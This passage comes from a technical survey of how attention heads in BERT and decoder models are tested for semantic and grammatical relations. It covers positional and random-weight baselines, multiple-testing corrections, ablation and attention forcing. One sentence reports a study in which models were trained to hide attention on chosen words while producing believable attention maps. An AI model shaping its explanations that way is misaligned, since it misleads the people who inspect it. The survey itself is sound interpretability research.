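Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both attend strongly from "agitated" to "he". Kovaleva and colleagues note that both averages exceed the 99th percentile for all heads, but this would be true of the two highest values in any set of 144 different numbers. A more informative comparison is with a head that spreads its attention evenly over 12 tokens, which would give each about 0.08. The test pools all roles, so it can't show whether either head treats a buyer differently from a seller.

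Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found a better candidate by varying the grammar. They wrote 1,200 sentences about events such as giving, in 12 structures, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". For each head in BERT, they trained a classifier on the attention weights between the content words of two sentences, to tell whether the two sentences had the same agent and patient (here the recipient) or had them swapped. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, and repeated this for every possible choice of two test structures.

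Layer 11, head 5 did best, with an accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). In this head, the verb and the direct object attend more to the agent than to the patient, and the patient attends more to the agent than the agent does to the patient. This holds in most of the structures, whether the agent comes first or last and whether or not it is the subject. A preference for the first noun or for the subject would not produce this pattern, so the evidence that this head follows semantic roles is stronger than the evidence for either of the FrameNet heads.

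Denning and colleagues' classifiers trained on layer outputs mostly scored below 0.6, in BERT and in three decoders. These classifiers used a single vector for the whole sentence, while the attention weights came from words that Denning and colleagues had already located. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict Chizhikova and colleagues. Heads compute their weights from the word vectors, so the weights can make information in those vectors easier to read but can't add any.

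Denning and colleagues tested attention only in BERT, because some links in their sentences require a word to attend to a later one, which a causal mask would block. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) studies a decoder, Qwen3-4B, and lists heads for verbs, objects and expressions of time, such as layer 6, head 2 (L6H2) for verbs. It selects heads that give these words more attention than other words. A head that attends to every verb from every position would therefore be selected, even if it never links a verb to its own object.

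### Heads that raise the probability of a related word

Attention weights don't show what a head does with the word it attends to. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this too in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. Earlier research had described induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Ren and colleagues looked for heads that attend to one word of a relation and raise the probability of the other. For example, a head might attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely, because pens are for writing.

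Their relation index for a head works as follows:

1. Take a position in the text after both words have appeared. Continue only if the head attends most to the first word, with more than 2.2 times the weight of the runner-up.
2. Translate the head's output into probabilities for the next token, as if no other part of the model contributed. Let $p_t$ be the probability of each earlier token $t$ and $\bar{p}$ the average of these.
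3. Keep only the amounts above average, and compute the second word's share of them:

$$q_t = \max(0,\; p_t - \bar{p}), \qquad a = \frac{q_{\text{second}}}{\sum_t q_t}$$

4. Average $a$ over all such positions and all pairs of words with the relation.

For example, if four earlier tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, their average is 0.15. Subtracting the average leaves 0.15 for the first token, 0.05 for the second and nothing for the other two. If "writing" is the token with probability 0.20, its share of what remains is 0.25.

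Ren and colleagues applied this to InternLM2-1.8B, a decoder with 384 heads, using 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations between entities. For each of seven relations, including part-of, used-for and comparison, they found 5 to 15 heads with a clearly raised index. For grammatical subjects and objects, the best heads reached about 0.3. As a baseline, they replaced the second word with the tenth token of the text, which gave less than 0.1.

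This baseline is too easy for the seven semantic relations. Many entities were multi-token phrases, so Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a capital letter. They also removed the most frequent function words. A head that attends to one capital letter and raises the probability of the others would then score well on all seven relations. The tenth token is usually an ordinary word, so the baseline wouldn't reveal this. Consistent with this explanation, some heads scored well on both directions of a relation, and different relations shared heads. A fairer baseline would pair each entity with an unrelated one from the same paragraph.

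The formula that Ren and colleagues print for step 2 is also odd, because it uses the vector of the current token, whereas a head's output comes from the tokens it attends to. If their code uses the same vector, the index doesn't measure what the head takes from "pen".

### What a probe can read and what a model uses

A successful probe supports only the claim that a simple formula can predict the relation between two words from the words themselves and the heads' numbers for them. It doesn't show that any one head specialises in the relation, or that the rest of the model uses the numbers in the same way. On the second point, Kovaleva and colleagues found that making either of their two heads attend evenly to all tokens didn't lower BERT's accuracy on any of the language tasks they tried, although tasks such as judging sentiment may not need semantic roles.

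Recent probes on decoders have the same limitation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Instead of attention weights, they probed each head's output, which includes the output-value side, just before the model wrote the second of two related names. With five examples of each of five relations, a linear probe chose the right relation up to 91.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

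When they kept only the part of each head's output that came from the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the evidence therefore reached the probe through other words, such as "crosses" in a sentence about a bridge and a river. A word graph that contained only the edge between the two names would miss this evidence.

Popovič and Färber also improved on using the probe's coefficients alone to identify important heads. They multiply each coefficient by the head's output on the example and add up the products for each head, so a large coefficient on a tiny output no longer makes a head seem important. When the probe had to choose among 16 relations, it was more precise for those whose signal came from a few heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 was 99% for the relation between a star and its constellation but only 40% for part-of. They stress that the head scores explain the probe's decision,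 not the language model's computation.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) show that the information readable from a model can differ greatly from the information it uses. They trained four small decoders, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, then had them answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. With the pretrained layers frozen, F1 was between 36% and 45%, compared with 24% to 26% for layers with random weights, so ordinary pretraining had made some information about roles readable. Training the whole model on the task raised F1 to between 45% and 66%.

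They then disabled the feed-forward neurons whose activity best indicated the agent. F1 on questions about agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 percentage points in the two smallest models, but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones (the latter from 9.6% to 24.0%). Each figure comes from a single run with a low starting score, but Griffiths and Musolesi found a similar trend with model size in GPT-2 and Pythia over five runs each. They disabled the neurons before training the models on the questions, so the models could also have learned to do without them. Although the experiment tested neurons, the same caution applies to heads, because a component that reliably indicates the agent may not help the model find it.

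*For What Reason?* (2026) uses both probing and activation patching to study causation and antithesis, relations between clauses that words such as "so" and "yet" can signal. Probes on several individual heads in layers 13 and 14 were almost perfect. Activation patching, which replaces a component's values on one input with its values on a contrasting input, showed that changing the attention output of the higher layers could alter the model's answer. This doesn't show which heads were responsible. One could test this by patching the heads with the best probes, then patching the same number of heads from the same layers whose probes did poorly, and comparing the effects.

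## Ruling out position, syntax and chance

Since disabling a head doesn't show what it tracks, researchers should rule out simpler explanations for a candidate head's attention before they intervene on it. Each of the following checks catches a different error:

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Compare with a rule that uses only distance | The head attends to a fixed position where the related word often stands |
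| Compare with the same model with random weights | The score comes from the input words or the method, not from training |
| Test pairs with the same grammatical link but not the relation | The head follows grammar |
| Choose the head on some examples and score it on others | The best of many heads was lucky |
| Use a stricter significance level | With many tests, some heads pass by chance |
| Try new sentence frames | The head fits a quirk of the test sentences |

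### Position

In "She bought the car", the verb comes two words before its object. Many English sentences follow this pattern, so a positional baseline that always predicts this distance is often right. Clark and colleagues compared the best fixed-distance rule with BERT's best head for each grammatical relation in newspaper text. The table gives some of their results in percent, with an example dependent and governor for each relation.

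| Relation | Best head | Head | Rule | Rule's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object ("car" → "bought") | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 2 to the left |
| Article ("the" → "car") | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 1 to the right |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" → "sold") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 1 to the right |
| Subject ("she" → "bought") | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 1 to the right |
| Particle ("up" → "gave") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 1 to the left |
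| Adjective ("red" → "car") | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 1 to the right |
| Noun compound ("coffee" → "shop") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 to the right |

Layer 8, head 10 beats the rule by 47 points on direct objects, so a fixed position can't explain its score. On noun compounds, layer 4, head 10 leads by only 0.2 points, and a head that always attended to the next word would do almost as well. But the same head leads by 42 points on passive auxiliaries, so it doesn't always attend to the next word. To find out what it does with compounds, one could score it only where the rule fails, such as in "coffee shop owner", where the annotation links "coffee" to "owner" rather than "shop".

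The rule's accuracy also limits how far a head can lead in percentage points. The rule for particles is right 91.4% of the time, so no head could lead by more than 8.6 points. Layer 6, head 7 leads by 7.7 points, so it makes about a tenth as many errors as the rule.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, set cut-offs for classifying heads in the encoders of translation models. They call a head positional if its strongest link goes to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than the positional baseline's. One head linked adverbs to verbs with 52% accuracy, against a baseline of 46%. This is 13% higher in relative terms but only 6 percentage points, so whether the head counts as syntactic depends on how one reads the cut-off. The margin also varies with the training text. The best head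 for linking verbs to their subjects beat the baseline by 10 points in a model trained on a standard translation collection, and by 32 points in one trained on film subtitles.

For coreference, a fixed distance is a poor guess because antecedents can be almost anywhere. The usual baseline picks the nearest mention, and BERT's layer 5, head 4 easily beats it. A stricter test would compare each antecedent with a mention of something else at about the same distance. Matching the distance matters because models generally represent nearby links better. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that probes recover grammatical relations from BERT less well as the words get further apart, and that the decline follows a regular curve.

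### Random weights

A model with random weights has the same architecture as the trained model but has learned nothing, so its accuracy must come from something other than training. A single trained head can usually beat it easily. Htut and colleagues tested 15 grammatical relations, and the best head of a random BERT scored between 11% and 22% on each. The positional baseline beat it on 14 of the 15. For adjectives, the random model scored 11.1% and the positional baseline 78.7%, so a head with 70% accuracy would do far better than the random model but still worse than guessing by position.

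Random weights are a more useful comparison for probes, which can learn from the words themselves. Clark and colleagues gave their probe the words and the attention of a BERT with trained word and position vectors but otherwise random weights. The probe found the right governor 30% of the time, compared with 77% when it used the fully trained model's attention. Always choosing the next word was right 26% of the time. So the probe's success depends heavily on what BERT learned in training.

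Other probing results are less convincing when compared with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random copies only at the middle layers. The individual words already carry much of this information, and random layers don't destroy it.

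To turn the comparison into a significance test, let $T$ be the score in the trained model and $T_b$ the score in the $b$-th of $B$ random ones. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random models do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is 1/101, so the number of random models limits how strong the evidence can be.

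*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* uses a control between a random model and a normal one, a RoBERTa trained on text with shuffled words. This model had learned which words occur together, but nothing about their order. The regular decline with distance disappeared, and the fitted curve explained a median of 10% of the variation, compared with 78% for BERT. So neither the scoring method nor the test corpus can have produced the decline by itself. A similar model could help check a candidate word sense head. If a head in the shuffled model links "lamb" to "marinated" equally well, the link may only reflect how often the two words occur together.

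### Syntax

A head can also follow a grammatical link that happens to connect words related in meaning. Jian and Reddy warned that an edge that looks syntactic may reflect coreference, and the reverse is just as possible.

A head may connect two words through a chain of dependencies. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that follow chains of two or three. In their annotation scheme for "He sat on the chair", "sat" governs "chair" and "chair" governs "on", so a head that links "on" to "sat" follows a path of two steps. They searched three decoders (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B) and the encoder BERT-large, using English web text. In the decoders, they counted a head as correct on a pair if the later word attended most to the earlier one.

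The table shows the percentage of each kind of link that the best head got right. The first figure covers all pairs, and the second leaves out pairs of neighbouring words.

| Link | Steps | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sat" and "chair" in "sat on the chair" | 1 | 40.5 / 40.7 | 31.1 / 31.4 | 26.6 / 26.2 |
| "sat" and "on" | 2 | 71.1 / 56.6 | 69.5 / 48.8 | 62.6 / 56.3 |
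| "tea" and "milk" in "tea and milk" | 1 | 39.1 / 39.1 | 47.9 / 47.8 | 45.6 / 45.6 |
| "tea" and "and" | 2 | 45.6 / 37.4 | 51.9 / 36.1 | 48.5 / 31.9 |
| "head" and "firm" in "head of a firm" | 1 | 42.3 / 42.6 | 45.1 / 45.1 | 31.8 / 32.0 |
| "head" and "of" | 2 | 76.4 / 37.3 | 82.9 / 41.5 | 78.8 / 44.0 |

Over all pairs, the two-step links always score higher than the matching one-step links, and the same holds for these three comparisons in BERT-large. Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns persist without neighbouring words, and that attention to the previous word therefore can't explain them. This is true of "sat" and "on". But when neighbours are excluded, the one-step link scores higher in all three decoders for "tea" and "and", and in two of them for "head" and "of", where about 85% of the pairs were neighbours. Excluding neighbours also doesn't rule out a preference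 for words two or three positions back, so a positional baseline for the remaining pairs would still be useful.

Some of these paths could easily be mistaken for coreference. In "the man who left", "man" governs "left", which governs "who". The best heads got links of this type right 61% to 69% of the time in the four models (with neighbours included). Since "who" refers to the man, such a head might look like a coreference head. But the same path also connects "post" and "I", which refer to different things, in one of Sashida and colleagues' examples, "Now that's a post I can relate to". A head that follows the path should link both pairs, while a coreference head should link only "who" to "man", but the published scores pool the two kinds of pair.

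Researchers can test for other relations in the same way, by keeping the grammar fixed while changing the meaning. "The lord hurt himself" and "The lord hurt him" have the same structure, but only "himself" can refer to the lord. If a head attends to "lord" equally from both pronouns, it probably links objects to subjects. To test for semantic roles, researchers can instead keep the roles fixed and change the grammar, as Denning and colleagues did with their active and passive sentences.

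Experiments that disable heads need these checks too. Sashida and colleagues selected the 120 heads in GPT-2 XL (10% of the total) that best linked pairs like "sat" and "on". They made these heads spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens, except the first, whose weight they left unchanged. The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 25 percentage points. It fell by only 5 points when they did the same to the heads that best linked pairs like "sat" and "chair". Both drops were larger than those from disrupting the same number of random heads. But the random heads may attend less to nearby words than the selected ones do, and disrupting 120 heads that attend to the last few words might do as much damage whether or not they track grammatical links. A better control would be a set of heads that attend over similar distances but score badly on the grammatical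 link.

### The best of many heads

Suppose that all of BERT's 144 heads find the right word 20% of the time, and that a researcher scores them on 100 examples. By luck, some will get more than 20 right and some fewer. If the heads are independent, the best one will typically score about 30%, and its apparent lead over the others is pure chance. For 144 heads with true accuracy $p$ and $N$ examples, the best score is roughly

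$$p + 2.6\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 10,000 examples the best head would score only about 21%, so selection is mainly a problem for small test sets. The problem is slightly worse in models with more heads. But Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often have similar attention patterns, which makes a lucky result less likely than it would be with 144 independent heads.

Significance tests have the same problem. If none of a model's 144 heads has a real connection to the relation, testing each one at the 5% level will still produce about seven false positives on average (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9%. For the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL, the expected number of false positives is 60.

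The simplest way to correct for selection is to choose the head on one set of examples and score it on another. In the example with 20% accuracy, the chosen head's score would drop to about 20% on the second set. The two sets should come from different documents, because sentences from one article tend to mention the same people and repeat the same phrases.

Researchers usually account for multiple tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 heads and a level of 5%, each head needs a p-value below 0.00035. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the correction for 120 comparisons at a level of 1%, so each comparison needs a p-value below about 0.00008. The correction keeps the probability of one or more false positives across all 120 comparisons below 1%.

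Bonferroni can be too strict for someone who wants a list of promising heads and can accept a few mistakes. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) instead applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction to 1,436 tests of language models. This limits the expected share of false finds among all the finds. For $m$ tests and a limit of $\alpha$, one sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest $k$ such that

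$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m\,(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m})}$$

The $k$ tests with the smallest p-values then count as finds. The method remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as tests of heads in the same model do. For 144 heads, it is stricter than Bonferroni when there are five finds or fewer and more lenient when there are six or more, so it is a poor choice for a relation that only one or two heads follow.

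Comparing a trained model with random models takes a lot of computation if each head gets its own test. With $B$ random models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would require at least 2,879 random models. Another method needs fewer models. It searches all the heads of each random model, keeps the best score, and compares it with the trained model's best score. This is a single test that accounts for selecting the best head, and 20 random models are enough to reach the 5% level. But it only shows that the trained model's best head beats the best heads of random models, and those may do worse than a positional rule, as with adjectives.

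Denning and colleagues tested BERT's heads for semantic roles on held-out sentence structures. They also corrected for 144 tests, and many heads remained significant. The best head (layer 11, head 5) was almost as accurate on pairs of sentences that differed in all three grammatical features the researchers varied (0.78) as on pairs that differed in none of them (0.80).

Denning and colleagues chose this head by its accuracy on the same test pairs they used to report the result. This may have inflated the 0.79, but not by much. They built their sentences from 50 sets of words. Even if these amounted to only 50 independent examples, the best of 144 heads guessing at random would score about 0.69, and the real number of comparisons was far larger.

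Testing a head on new sentence frames, such as Rivière and Trott's "friendly sort of lamb" phrases, catches errors that more examples in the old frame would repeat. Held-out sentences in the old frame or a correction for multiple tests would not have shown that their head was a previous-word head, because it did attend to the cue and only the interpretation of that attention was in doubt.

### The sieve bias score

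Researchers have used different scores and cut-offs for different kinds of head, which makes their results hard to compare. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed a single score for all of them. For each token, they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with a certain role should attend to. A sieve for coreference would contain the tokens of a mention's antecedents. The sieve bias score divides the average weight on the tokens in the sieve by the average weight on all tokens. For a token $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens, with sieve $S$, it is

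$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}} = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

The second form follows because the weights from one token sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

Suppose an attention head assigns a weight of 0.30 from a pronoun to a one-token antecedent. In a text of 20 tokens, an even share would be 0.05, so the score is 0.30/0.05 = 6. In a text of 128 tokens, an even share is about 0.0078, and the same weight scores 38.4. The higher score is partly justified, because finding one token among 128 is harder than finding one among 20. But scores from texts of different lengths aren't comparable, and a few long texts can dominate an average. Dividing the weight on the antecedent by the weight on another mention in the same text would avoid the problem, because the length cancels out.

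Pande and colleagues assign a role to a head if its mean score is significantly above a threshold. They set the threshold at 3, the next whole number above the average score of about 2.8 in their data, and used 1,000 inputs and a one-tailed test at the 5% level. The share of attention a head needs to reach a score of 3 depends on the length of the text. If its sieve contains one token, the head must give that token 15% of its attention in a 20-token text but only 2.3% in a 128-token text. If the sieve contains five tokens, they must together receive 75% in the short text and 12% in the long one.

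Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, which Pande and colleagues take as a sign that the test gives clear answers. Correcting for multiple tests, which they don't mention, would therefore probably change little. But with large samples, even tiny differences produce p-values close to 0 or 1. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a head's scores have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1. With 25 texts, the p-value is about 0.3. With 1,000 texts it is below 0.001, although the mean is just as close to the threshold. With 100,000 texts, even a mean of 3.01 would give a p-value that low. A p-value should therefore be reported with the mean score and its range.

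The test also doesn't solve the problem that led Pande and colleagues to propose it. They object to simple averages because a head's scores can vary widely and a few high ones can inflate the mean, but their test also relies on the mean. A head that scores 15 on a fifth of the texts and 1 on the rest has a mean of 3.8 and would easily pass with 1,000 texts, even though it shows no preference in four-fifths of them. Reporting the share of texts in which a head exceeds the threshold would reveal this.

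Pande and colleagues tested each role separately, so a head could have several. They trained their own BERT and adapted it to four language tasks. On average, 73% of the heads attended to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and separate passages, and only 9% had none of the roles tested. One head in layer 7 had eight of the nine roles in a finer classification. On average across the four tasks, 71% of the heads that followed grammatical relations also counted as local, meaning they favoured tokens within two positions (range 42% to 89%).

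Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to grammatically related words often being close together. If so, many heads may have been assigned the grammatical role only because they attend to neighbouring tokens, and the sieve bias score can't be used to identify them. One could remove from the grammatical sieves all tokens within two positions of the attending token and see which heads still pass.

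## Testing whether the model depends on the head

A head that passes these checks probably attends along the relation itself, but the model may not use the information from that head, or may get the same information elsewhere. To test whether the model depends on the head, researchers alter the head and see whether the model's output changes.

### Do attention weights explain the output?

Many early users of attention assumed that a word with a large weight was responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that, if this were true, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different output.

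Jain and Wallace tested BiLSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, with one layer of attention on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but barely changed the output. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave practically the same output. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output.

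Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had computed new weights separately for each review and inserted them into the model, which doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. A news classifier with its attention weights fixed to be equal reached an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for normal attention.

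Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention. This worked fairly well. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906 (the original had 0.902), although its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. But the original weights were more useful for guiding a simpler network that looks at each word separately. That network reached 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the weights of a model trained to differ even more. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though a model could make the same predictions with others. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to put little attention on chosen words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable as explanations.

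None of this affects the claim that a head attends along a relation, or that someone could predict the relation from its weights, because both claims are only about the weights. The dispute is about whether the weights also show that the model depends on the head.

Neither side tested transformer heads, where this step is probably even riskier. In the BiLSTMs, everything the classifier received passed through one layer of attention, but a transformer has hundreds of heads and can often do without one of them. Jain and Wallace also suspected that the vector at "waste" contains information about other words, a problem that transformers share. When they used a simple encoder that doesn't mix words, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

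*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies this question in decoders, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It first confirms that the intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The first step is needed because an intervention that hardly changes the attention can't show that attention is irrelevant.

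### Removing, flattening and blocking

The main interventions differ in how much of the head they change:

| Intervention | What it changes | What a drop in performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the output | Everything the head contributes | The model needs something from the head |
| Make the attention uniform | Where the head reads from | The model needs the head to read selectively |
| Block chosen words | Whether the head reads those words | The model needs the head to read those words |
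| Force a set weight | How much the head reads those words | The model needs roughly the original amount |

To remove a head, a researcher can replace its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average output over many texts (mean ablation). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting the output into an average and a deviation that depends on the text $x$:

$$o_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

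Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_i(x)$. If a head adds almost the same vector in every text and later layers have adapted to it, zero ablation might do a lot of damage even though the head provides no information about the current text, while mean ablation would do almost no damage.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. A third option is resample ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines as replacing the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. This avoids giving later layers an average vector that the head may never produce.

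Removing a head also changes the input to every later layer, so later heads may attend to different words. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) controls for this by running the model twice. The first run records all the attention weights, and the second removes the head but uses the recorded weights for every other head. The results were similar with and without this control.

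All these versions of removal are limited because they remove everything the head does. If a head links pronouns to antecedents and also verbs to subjects, removing it could make pronoun translation worse because it disrupts the link between verbs and subjects.

A more precise method leaves the output-value side alone and disables only the query-key side. In a decoder, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this by making each token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. If we count tokens from 1, the weights are

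$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Setting the query and key matrices to zero, as Rivière and Trott did with their word sense heads, has essentially the same effect. In "Mary left because she", "she" would give each of the four tokens a weight of 0.25, so the weight on "Mary" would fall from 0.76 to 0.25. The head still attends to "Mary" somewhat, so a short test sentence may hide the model's dependence on the head. At the three-hundredth token of a long text, the weight would be only 0.003. The head also starts attending to words it previously gave little weight, which may cause some of the damage.

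An even more specific test is blocking, where the researcher sets the score for a chosen pair of words to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. If "she" can't attend to "Mary", the softmax divides the weight among the other three tokens in their original proportions, so "left" and "she" get 0.42 each and "because" gets 0.16.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used attention blocking to study how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. When the model chooses between similar codes, layer 30, head 11 (L30H11) puts 0.33 of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code. Blocking this attention removed the head's entire effect on the choice, but blocking attention to matched words elsewhere removed none of it. A comparable test for coreference would block a pronoun's attention to its antecedent and, separately, to another person's name that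 receives a similar weight.

### Matched control heads

Any intervention damages a model to some extent, so researchers need to know how much damage changing other heads would do. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its mathematics score by 6.0% on average, far less than removing the five selected heads. But the standard deviation was 5.8, so a single random set would have been a poor control.

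The control heads should resemble the candidate heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) draws random heads from specific layers, which is useful because a change in an early layer passes through more of the model than a change in a late one. For a coreference head, good controls would also attend over similar distances and have outputs of similar size.

Some heads matter for almost everything a model does. Saha Roy measured the effect of removing each of the 1,600 heads in Qwen3-14B at positions in ordinary prose, where the model wasn't choosing a code. He treated a random letter as the correct answer at these positions. Even there, 309 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one. He therefore subtracted each head's effect in ordinary prose from its effect when the model was choosing a code. The eight heads with the largest remaining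 effect accounted for 62% of the model's preference for a code's first letter, while eight random heads accounted for almost none. A test for coreference could similarly subtract a head's effect on words that have no antecedent.

### Forcing attention to a set value

In 2024, *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* introduced a method that can set an attention weight to any value between 0 and 1. The method can therefore test whether more attention would help, whereas blocking can only lower the weight.

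Let $T$ be the set of target tokens and $C$ the share of attention they should receive from token $i$. The method leaves all other scores alone and gives every target token the same new score $\tilde{s}$. Let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. The softmax then gives the targets a total share of

$$C = \frac{|T|\,e^{\tilde{s}}}{|T|\,e^{\tilde{s}} + R}$$

Solving for $\tilde{s}$ gives the formula:

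$$\tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|T|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin T} e^{s_{ik}}\right)$$

With one target token and $C = 0.99$, the fraction is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the new score is the log of 99 times the sum of the other scores' exponentials. In "Mary left because she", the other three scores are 1, 0 and 1, and their exponentials sum to 2.72 + 1 + 2.72 = 6.44. The new score for "Mary" is log(99 × 6.44), or about 6.46, instead of 3. To reduce the weight to 0.01, the score would be log(6.44/99), or about −2.73. If the tokenizer had split "Mary" into two pieces, each would get half of the 0.99.

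The remaining 0.01 goes to the other tokens in their original proportions. Those tokens lose almost all their weight, so the 2024 study ignores drops in accuracy at $C = 0.99$ and counts only rises.

But a rise doesn't mean that the head was already tracking the relation, because the researcher uses an annotation to direct the head's attention to the antecedent. Elhage and colleagues observed that some heads simply copy gender and number from whatever tokens they attend to. Such a head would help the model choose a pronoun once the researcher directed its attention to the right noun.

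### The first translation study

English "it" can be translated into German as "er", "sie" or "es", depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. In "The lamp is old. It is broken", the correct translation is "sie", because "Lampe" is feminine. ContraPro is a collection of 12,000 such examples, each with three translations that differ only in the pronoun. The model is right if it assigns the highest probability to the correct translation.

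In the 2024 study, Maka and his co-authors tested two encoder-decoder translation models, OPUS-MT (6 layers, 8 heads) and a small version of NLLB-200 (12 layers, 16 heads). They set each head's attention to 0.01 and to 0.99 for several relations, such as the link from the position where the model chooses a German pronoun to that pronoun's German antecedent.

The heads in the decoder had the largest effects. For layer 6, head 4 of OPUS-MT's decoder, a weight of 0.01 cost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and a weight of 0.99 added more than 5. The model clearly depended on this head's attention, yet more of it would have helped. Other heads behaved quite differently:

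- Some attended along the relation, and accuracy fell when the weight was lowered but didn't rise when it was raised. These heads were probably already doing as much as they could.
- Some attended along the relation, but neither change made a difference.
- Some hardly attended along the relation, but improved accuracy when forced to.

For translation into French, several of NLLB's encoder heads attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, but neither raising nor lowering these attention weights in any of them affected the model's accuracy. The model was already right about 92% of the time, which left less room for improvement, but this can't explain why lowering the weights did no harm.

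The researchers also trained selected heads to attend more strongly without the annotation. With one sentence of context, forcing layer 6, head 4 raised OPUS-MT's accuracy from 78.4% to 83.5%, and training the head raised it to 82.1%. With three sentences of context, forcing raised accuracy from 79.1% to 86.3%, but training raised it only to 82.0%. A trained head has to find the right noun itself, which is harder among more sentences, while forcing uses the annotation to identify it.

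### Using gradients to shortlist heads

Forcing requires a separate test run for each combination of head and relation. EuroLLM 9B has 1,344 heads, so ten relations would take 13,440 runs over the whole test set, or about 5,824 GPU hours. In a September 2026 study, Maka and colleagues use gradients to choose which combinations to test.

They first define a loss that is positive only when the model prefers a wrong word:

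$$L = \max(0,\; p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}})$$

Here $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the likeliest wrong word. If the model gives "es" a probability of 0.5 and the correct "sie" 0.2, the loss is 0.3. If "sie" is the likeliest, the loss is 0 and the example has no influence. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A head's score for a relation is

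$$G = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\;\max_{i,j}\left(-\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\right)$$

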